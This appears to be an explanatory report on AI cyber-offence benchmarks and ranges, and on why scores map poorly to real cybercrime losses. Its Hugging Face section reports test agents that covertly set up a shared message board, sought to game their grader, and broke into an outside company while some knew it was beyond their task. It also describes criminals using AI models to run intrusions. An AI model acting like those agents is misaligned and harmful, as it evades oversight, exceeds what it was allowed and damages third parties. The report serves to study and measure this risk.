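AISI has the longest public series of results that covers both exercises and ranges. For its exercises, it calculates a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest.

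In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the model's time horizon precisely. For these tests, AISI set a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable, but it allows up to 40 times as many on its cyber ranges.

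The first range a model completed was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

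A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had always failed. With so few attempts, two versions with the same true success rate on The Last Ones would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of an improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

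A model's score also depends on what is counted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores a model on how many it reaches. Opus 4.6 scores 50% if steps are counted but zero if only complete takeovers are. A risk model like SaferAI's would need the share of attempts that end in a complete takeover, although an attacker who gets halfway may already have stolen passwords to use or sell.

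AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has automated security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

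GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped its twelfth. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the single fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

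A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds. But even 78% would be a very high rate for a range that AISI had expected to last much longer.

### What the conditions change

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show how much help a criminal with an ordinary account would get. Such a criminal might get more help from GPT-5.6 Sol than from Astra, even though Sol is the weaker model. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of the requests for forbidden cyber help, while Astra refused 91.5%.

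A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login details, but they were in much the same position as an attacker who had already broken in. The results therefore provide little evidence about the first stage of an attack. If an attacker gets into only 30% of networks like this one, a model that always succeeds once inside has an overall success rate of 30%.

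No security staff were watching the network either. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder each hour. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours per attack, would escape detection about 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, about 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be about four times as likely to finish undetected, although both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy. The 5% is invented, and a model might work more quietly and more slowly on a monitored network. Still, damage estimates based on the range should account for the time per attack as well as the success rate.

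Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make the attack harder, since the model has fewer ways in, or easier, since it has less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the range requires. That is a fair description of their abilities, but they could do worse against real companies, where defenders might stop them.

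### Did the exercises foretell the results?

Rising scores on AISI's cyber exercises were a correct sign that whole attacks would become possible. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time and was the first model to take over a whole cyber range.

Earlier test results were a poor guide to how quickly models would improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before Mythos Preview, could solve tasks that take experts 16 minutes. If the best models had improved from there at the rate AISI estimated in February, they would have reached about 40 minutes by April, but Mythos Preview was solving tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Expert summaries went out of date just as quickly. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could not reliably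 carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people.

The exercises also distinguished poorly between the best models. Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the two can be compared on several kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's single exercises: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's single exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
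| Irregular's single exercises: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular's multi-stage scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real software and devices) | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |

The models are only six points apart on the network exercises, but on Zero Energy one always fails and the other always succeeds. This is partly because small differences compound over a long attack. A model that passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time would complete all of them in only 19% of attempts, while one that passes each step 99% of the time would do so in 72%. This calculation simplifies real attacks, where a model can often recover from a failed step. But single exercises hardly test recovery, so they could also miss a large difference in how well models recover.

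A model's result on one cyber range may not predict its result on another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A company that tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on both ranges could reasonably have concluded that well-defended networks were still safe from AI, but results from the next models would soon have disproved this.

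Avoiding detection is the one skill in the table that hardly improved. Zero Energy had no staff to detect an intruder, so it may not have tested the skill the models were worst at. The relative strengths of models have also changed since 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. The tests differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the stage of an attack where AI is weakest may change from one year to the next, and a risk model that assumes otherwise could soon be wrong.

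FrontierCyber also shows that difficulty ratings can be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. These results are further evidence against SaferAI's assumption that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve easier ones.

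AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own February estimate for hacking. This is some evidence that coding and hacking abilities improve together, though two trends can rise at similar rates for unrelated reasons.

### Trials with people

In a hacking trial run by RAND, participants had eight hours to work on a set of exercises, either without AI or with the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the uplift from AI was statistically insignificant. Even with AI, both novices and more technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity, almost never solved the harder exercises.

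RAND then gave the same exercises to two models available in April 2026, running in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands by themselves. Claude Code solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The first result was therefore a poor guide to the risk within about eight months, because the trial had measured how much a chatbot helps a person do the work, and agents had since begun doing the work themselves. A developer that had used the trial to set the uplift in its risk model to zero would soon have had to replace that number. Some experts in SaferAI's pilot expected little uplift because few criminals know how to use AI well. The follow-up weakens that argument, because installing the program and asking plainly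 was enough for exercises like these.

But RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves in the follow-up, so they didn't measure how many novices would install the software, choose a suitable target and know what to do after getting in. A new trial could give agents to a random half of a group of novices and ask both halves to attack a practice network with active defenders. It would need to be quick, because the agents would probably improve before the researchers published.

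Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model find and use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Testers who don't fully reset a system between runs could therefore overstate a model's ability. In a real company, an incomplete clean-up after one attack could make the next one cheaper.

### Saturated tests and their replacements

By 2026, scores on several sets of exercises were close to the maximum. AISI's suite could no longer measure the best models, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single exercises at least once. RAND thinks hacking exercises in general may be close to saturation, and that ranges without defenders may soon be too.

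Rebuilding a test from recent flaws, as with ExploitBench, keeps it hard for a while. But accounts of those flaws will soon be in the training data too, so someone has to rebuild the test every few months, and scores from different versions can't be compared directly. FrontierCyber has a similar problem because companies keep updating the real products it uses. Irregular made a fair comparison of its two models by using the same snapshot of the benchmark for both, but as time passes, more of the flaws in an old snapshot will be ones that companies have already fixed.

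Another option is to use longer scenarios, such as those in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which require a model to plan, keep to constraints, choose between several routes and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 long scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. The test is therefore nearly saturated for attacks that a criminal can try repeatedly, but not for those that allow only one attempt.

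More realistic ranges take a long time to build and may not last, as Zero Energy showed. AISI plans a new version with separate tests for attacks from outside the network and attacks from a foothold inside it, which would fix the problem the setup error caused. AISI and RAND also want ranges with active defenders.

Adding defenders would make a test more realistic, but human defenders would make it harder to repeat. The result might depend on how skilled or tired the team is, and people who have seen a model attack many times will recognise its methods. Automated defenders would behave the same way each time, but real attackers usually face people too. A reasonable compromise would be to test every new model against automated defenders and a few important ones against human teams as well, then check whether the models tested both ways rank in the same order.

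### The case for imperfect tests

Tests that leave out so much can still be useful, partly because anyone can repeat them. A set of 12 runs on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $2,000 at the median. AISI can run the same test on the next model and learn how much has changed. It could never do this with crime records, because the attackers, victims and defences change every year. The comparison between models is valid even if nobody knows how much damage either would do.

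Tests also give results early, whereas evidence from real crimes would arrive only after some people had become victims. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before OpenAI launched it, so OpenAI could consider the model's abilities when deciding who should have access to the less restricted version.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing may catch a danger that a risk assessment missed. But they argue that researchers have limited time and should spend it on the abilities most likely to cause harm. Researchers can combine the two approaches by testing every ability with exercises, which take little time to run, and reserving ranges that take five months to build for attacks that criminals have a reason to carry out.

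Trends in test scores can also support estimates for future models. The Frontier Model Forum cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, and it considers the forecast largely correct. OpenAI's figures put the best score at about 81% in February 2026, so the forecast was a little high at that point but much better than assuming no change. However, harm is harder to forecast than a score, and by that month OpenAI had concluded that the score no longer measured the ability of the best models.

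Epoch AI reports that some people doubt Claude Mythos is so dangerous, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a prediction of catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary crime won't rise, since crime could rise a great deal without a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 also launched with safeguards, so its launch doesn't test what would happen without them.

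The forecasts would be more useful if testers recorded them in advance. AISI could use a new model's exercise scores to predict its success rate on a range, publish that prediction before the test, and report the error afterwards. Thesis9 notes that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts of cyber ability upwards during 2026. If forecasts keep turning out too low, forecasters can correct for this by predicting faster progress than their trend lines show.

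## What records of cybercrime and AI incidents show

AI models became much better at coding and hacking between 2024 and 2026. If higher scores lead to more damage, crime figures should eventually rise. Some have risen and others have fallen. The official yearly figures stop at the end of 2025, a few months before a model first took over a whole practice network in AISI's tests.

### How much damage there is already

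GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 earlier estimates of worldwide damage, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Security companies produced some of the highest, and they have a commercial reason to make the problem look large. GovAI instead added up three parts:

- about $200 billion a year that individuals lose, based on a US academic survey of victims
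- about $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, based on a UK government survey
- about $100 billion in other spending on defence, based on figures for global cybersecurity spending

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations, which are harder to price. GovAI scaled up two national surveys to cover the whole world, so the total's accuracy depends on how similar victims elsewhere are to American individuals and British firms. The total also counts security spending as damage, so it would rise if companies spent more on security because they feared AI, even if criminals stole nothing extra.

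A 20% increase would add $100 billion, which some companies already treat as severe enough to require more safeguards. GovAI points out that criminals could cause such an increase just by carrying out existing kinds of attack more efficiently. But the percentage increase needed to add $100 billion depends on the true total. It would be 100% if the total is $100 billion, and 10% if it is $1 trillion.

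The $500 million in the fictional Cybench rule is a thousandth of GovAI's central estimate. An increase of that size would not be noticeable in the total if it came from 500 extra attacks that cost $1 million each, though a single $500 million attack would be hard to miss.

GovAI concludes that existing data can't directly show an increase due to AI. The wide interval is part of the reason, but the larger problem is that the errors change from year to year, partly because a few huge losses dominate any sample. If every year's estimate were wrong by the same factor, a 20% increase would still show up as 20%.

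Suppose a survey of 10,000 firms finds 500 victims, and the standard deviation of their losses is five times the average loss. The standard error of the average is then about 22%, and the standard error of the difference between two such surveys is about 32%. For a 20% increase to exceed two standard errors, each survey would need about 5,000 victims, and therefore about 100,000 firms. Surveys of that size could detect a rise in losses but not its cause.

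### What the yearly figures show

Americans reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives $20.9 billion for 2025, an increase of 26%. According to the FBI, fraud made up 85% of the 2025 total, and investment scams alone accounted for $8.6 billion. Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI considers this figure too low because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. Because most reported losses come from fraud, the FBI total mostly measures how well criminals deceive people, which neither SWE-bench nor Cybench tests.

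For 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of almost $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. Even if all of these losses were new in 2025 and impossible without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the year's increase in losses. The real effect could be larger, since victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI, or smaller, since many of these scams would have worked without it.

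The Consumer Federation of America estimates that the true US loss to online scams and crimes was $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, whose AI figure is $893 million. The $6.3 billion estimate is therefore probably scaled up from the same complaints and is not independent evidence.

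Ransomware payments, by contrast, rose 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to US Treasury data described in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that payments fell by another 8% in 2025, from $892 million to $820 million. However, Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and later raised it by almost 10%, which is more than the fall it now reports. It expects that the 2025 figure may also end up above $900 million.

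Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025, but the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29% and total payments fell by 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. These figures imply that about 31% fewer victims paid and that the average payment rose by about a third. AI could explain this pattern if it helped gangs attack more companies while companies got better at recovering without paying, but gangs may also have attacked more companies for some other reason or exaggerated their lists of victims. Total damage may have risen even though payments fell, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

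Insurers know how many customers they cover, so unlike the FBI or Chainalysis, they can calculate a rate of attack. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that large companies insured by Chubb made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15, but that the average size of their claims nearly doubled. The cost per policy therefore rose by up to a third. The average claim fell by a third for small companies and rose by almost a quarter for medium-sized ones. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that the number of claims did not change in the first half of 2025, while their average size fell by more than 50%. It attributes this drop to larger companies' investments in security.

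Resilience, one of the few cyber insurers with figures for 2026, recorded no losses in the first half of the year from AI-specific methods, such as the misuse of AI agents, according to Reinsurance News. Its losses could still include ordinary phishing that criminals wrote with AI. Resilience thinks AI is making existing methods more effective, and notes that incidents involving human error, such as phishing, made up 85.3% of its losses, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024.

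That comparison is misleading because losses through vendors fell from 81.5% of the total to 2.3% over the same period. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) explains that they fell because no vendor suffered an attack as damaging as the one on Change Healthcare in 2024. If vendor losses and human-error losses don't overlap, human error's share of non-vendor losses fell slightly, from about 96% in 2024 to 87% in 2026.

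AI should affect the time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it sooner than it affects losses, because writing attack code is close to what hacking benchmarks test. But Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated that the average time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI models could do much of this work alone. Because it has little room left to fall, a further drop would be weak evidence about AI.

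| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | about 60% (early 2025) | about 81% (February 2026) | up 21 points |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | up 26% |
| Ransomware payments (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million so far | down 8%, perhaps up 1% after revision |
| Large companies' claims per 100 policies (Chubb) | 15 | 10 | down 33% |
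| Medium-sized companies' average claim (Chubb) | $619,000 | $759,000 | up 23% |
| Small companies' average claim (Chubb) | $215,000 | $142,000 | down 34% |

Two years of data can't give a meaningful conversion rate between SWE-bench scores and financial losses, because they can't separate the effect of AI from changes in policing, companies' security or the price of cryptocurrency. Nobody knows what losses would have been without AI, and they might have fallen. Dividing the increase in losses reported to the FBI by the increase in the SWE-bench score gives an increase of about $200 million per percentage point, but the same calculation with ransomware payments gives a decrease of about $3.4 million per point.

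The 2025 figures also can't show the effect of Claude Mythos Preview or the models that later took over Zero Energy, because all of them appeared in 2026. The lack of a clear jump in 2025 is some evidence that models as capable as that year's would not cause a catastrophe, but it is hardly any evidence about current models.

### Known cases of criminals using AI

Reports from AI companies and security researchers give more detail about individual crimes than the yearly totals do. The table lists some of the main cases from 2025 and 2026.

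| Case | AI model | What the AI did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Helped automate the attacks, including the search for targets' weaknesses | Ransom demands of up to six figures, payments unknown |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters gang, 2026 | Claude, version not stated | In one theft, nearly all the work | Over a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment card records |
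| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Claude, version not stated | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, sorted stolen data | More than 300,000 identity records from one agency |
| Planned mass attack, 2026 | Unknown, probably not Google's Gemini | Helped find an unknown flaw and write code to exploit it | None known |

The first case comes from Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. The next two come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another attack, they used one stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

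Anthropic also describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks campaigns against this many victims would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That fits RAND's finding that AI agents could solve exercises that people using chatbots had failed to solve.

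The last case in the table involved a flaw in a popular administration tool that let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as part of a move towards using AI at industrial scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the attack, and the tool's maker has issued a fix. Google says it "may have prevented" the attack by finding the flaw first, and beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. Having a model that could produce the exploit was therefore not enough to cause damage, because the criminals still had to deploy the exploit before anyone noticed.

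Companies' descriptions of misuse changed over this period. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that criminals were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while it ran. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

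These cases show that criminals use AI for real attacks, but the cases are hard to connect to a benchmark score because Anthropic names only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, which include models with very different scores. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, probably because it had restricted access to them and added stronger safeguards. A chart of known misuse against benchmark scores would therefore reflect access more than capability, and would make the most capable models look the safest.

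The reports also rarely include a sum of money. One group sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data, but that figure doesn't measure the loss. Anthropic chose the cases because they were new or notable and says they aren't typical, so multiplying their average damage by the number of banned accounts would greatly overstate the total.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

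In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any criminal directing them. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a flag. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model never intended for release, and says the models ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

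METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but one agent stuck on its task found a way to leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

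Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited. They soon worked out how to generate the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the program never made that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

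On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face passwords or access keys exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Some agents recognised that this was outside their task but continued, partly to help the other agents. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July.

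Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for the damage. GovAI's definition of damage includes the cost of investigating, and METR's team alone used about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their remit did not include measuring how far the break-in reached.

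A risk model like SaferAI's would have put the chance of this attack at zero, because its formula starts with the number of malicious attackers and there were none. Its access factor would also have been zero, because no customer could use the research model. A company that uses a model's benchmark score to decide whether to release it would not have learned of the risk in time either, because the attack happened while the company was measuring the score.

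The score would also have been a misleading guide to harm. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. If the agents had failed those tasks without cheating, the score would have been lower and nobody would have been harmed. The danger came from agents that were both persistent and capable enough to break into another company, and a benchmark score measures only capability.

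A developer could add a term for testing, based on the number of test runs, the chance of an escape in each run, and the damage per escape. For example, if a company runs 30,000 agents and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking an outside system, the chance of at least one attack is about 26%. But the Hugging Face agents didn't act independently. Hundreds joined within hours after the first few showed that an attack was possible, so a developer would also have to estimate how easily its agents can recruit each other.

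Estimating cyber harm from benchmark scores would require a full count of past escapes by AI agents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* gives that claim some support, reporting that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reaching the internet in late May.

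Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants court-ordered changes and penalties of $2,500 per violation. That amount is fixed by law and doesn't measure the damage. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

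### What the records miss

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice figure that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. A low reporting rate wouldn't affect trends much if it stayed constant, but small changes in it have large effects. If the rate rose from 15% to 18%, reported crime would rise by 20% even if the amount of crime stayed the same. A publicity campaign or a new law requiring companies to report could cause such a rise.

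Failed attacks are even less visible. A company may not notice an attempt that its firewall blocked, and would have little reason to report it. But a risk model has to include the number of attempts as well as successes, because a 50% rise in successful attacks could come from more attempts, better attempts or weaker defences, and each would call for a different safeguard. Google's foiled case is on record only because Google found the flaw and chose to publish. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) lists it in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, which takes its cases from events already made public.

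Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. They can look for traces in malware, such as requests to a language model, or for an attacker who types faster than any person could. But attackers can fake or hide these signs, and most victims don't investigate deeply enough to look for them. The best evidence is in the AI companies' logs, which record what each user asked for. But a criminal can divide an attack among several companies' models so that no company sees the whole attack. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report used stolen customer keys, which made their requests look like those of legitimate businesses.

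AI companies have no logs of open-weight models that criminals run on their own computers. As these models improve and safeguards on closed models get stricter, more criminals will probably switch to open-weight models. Anthropic might then report less misuse each year even as AI-assisted crime grew. Reports by AI companies are therefore useful for learning what criminals can do with AI, but a poor basis for counting AI-assisted crimes each year.

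### Data that could test a mapping

No known forecast that links a benchmark score to an amount of damage can be checked for accuracy yet. SaferAI's nine models estimate losses in narrow scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small firms by small groups, and nobody publishes actual losses for those categories. The worm forecasts depend on assumptions that didn't come true, and the broader surveys cover periods ending in 2030 or 2050.

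SaferAI's prediction of a large rise in ransomware attacks per group comes closest to being testable. It applies once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which no known model was close to doing in 2025, so the 50% rise in claimed victims that year doesn't confirm it. Because a rise that large can happen without such a model, any later increase will be harder to interpret.

Counting attacks would be a faster test than adding up losses. Researchers could count them with *honeypots*, decoy systems built to attract attackers, which *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests using to study AI agents. If a network of honeypots recorded 1,000 independent attacks a month, random variation would be only about 3%, so a 20% rise would be detectable within a month or two. Honeypots also record failed attacks. To estimate how many attackers are AI agents, researchers could plant instructions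 that a person would ignore but an agent might follow. Honeypots couldn't measure damage, because attacks on decoys don't cause real losses.

The release of a strong open-weight model would provide a natural experiment. Criminals everywhere get access on the same day, so researchers could compare attacks in the weeks before and after. They could also compare attacks that the model should make easier, such as exploiting recently published flaws, with ones it shouldn't affect, such as theft by employees. If only the first kind increased, AI would be a more likely cause than a general rise in crime. Criminals may take months to adopt a model, which would make the effect harder to detect, but with several releases a year, researchers could repeat the comparison.

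To measure the financial losses from attacks, insurers could record for every claim how the attacker got in, whether there was evidence of AI, and the full cost, including downtime. They would need to follow the same companies from year to year, because a change in an insurer's customers can change its claims even when crime stays the same. AI companies could then give a trusted organisation the dates and targets of the attacks they find in their logs, to match with insurers' claims. This would link particular models to particular losses, at least for closed models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a public exchange for pooling this kind of information, since each company now sees only part of an attack and publishes only what is in its interest.

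GovAI also suggests tracking signs that are easier to measure, including AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. Employment is a promising sign because a gang that replaces its staff with AI has presumably found that AI works, regardless of its benchmark score. Data on accidents is missing, and developers would have to supply it by publishing every escape during testing along with the number of runs. Without the number of runs, 80 incidents could mean that escapes are common or that OpenAI runs an enormous number of tests.
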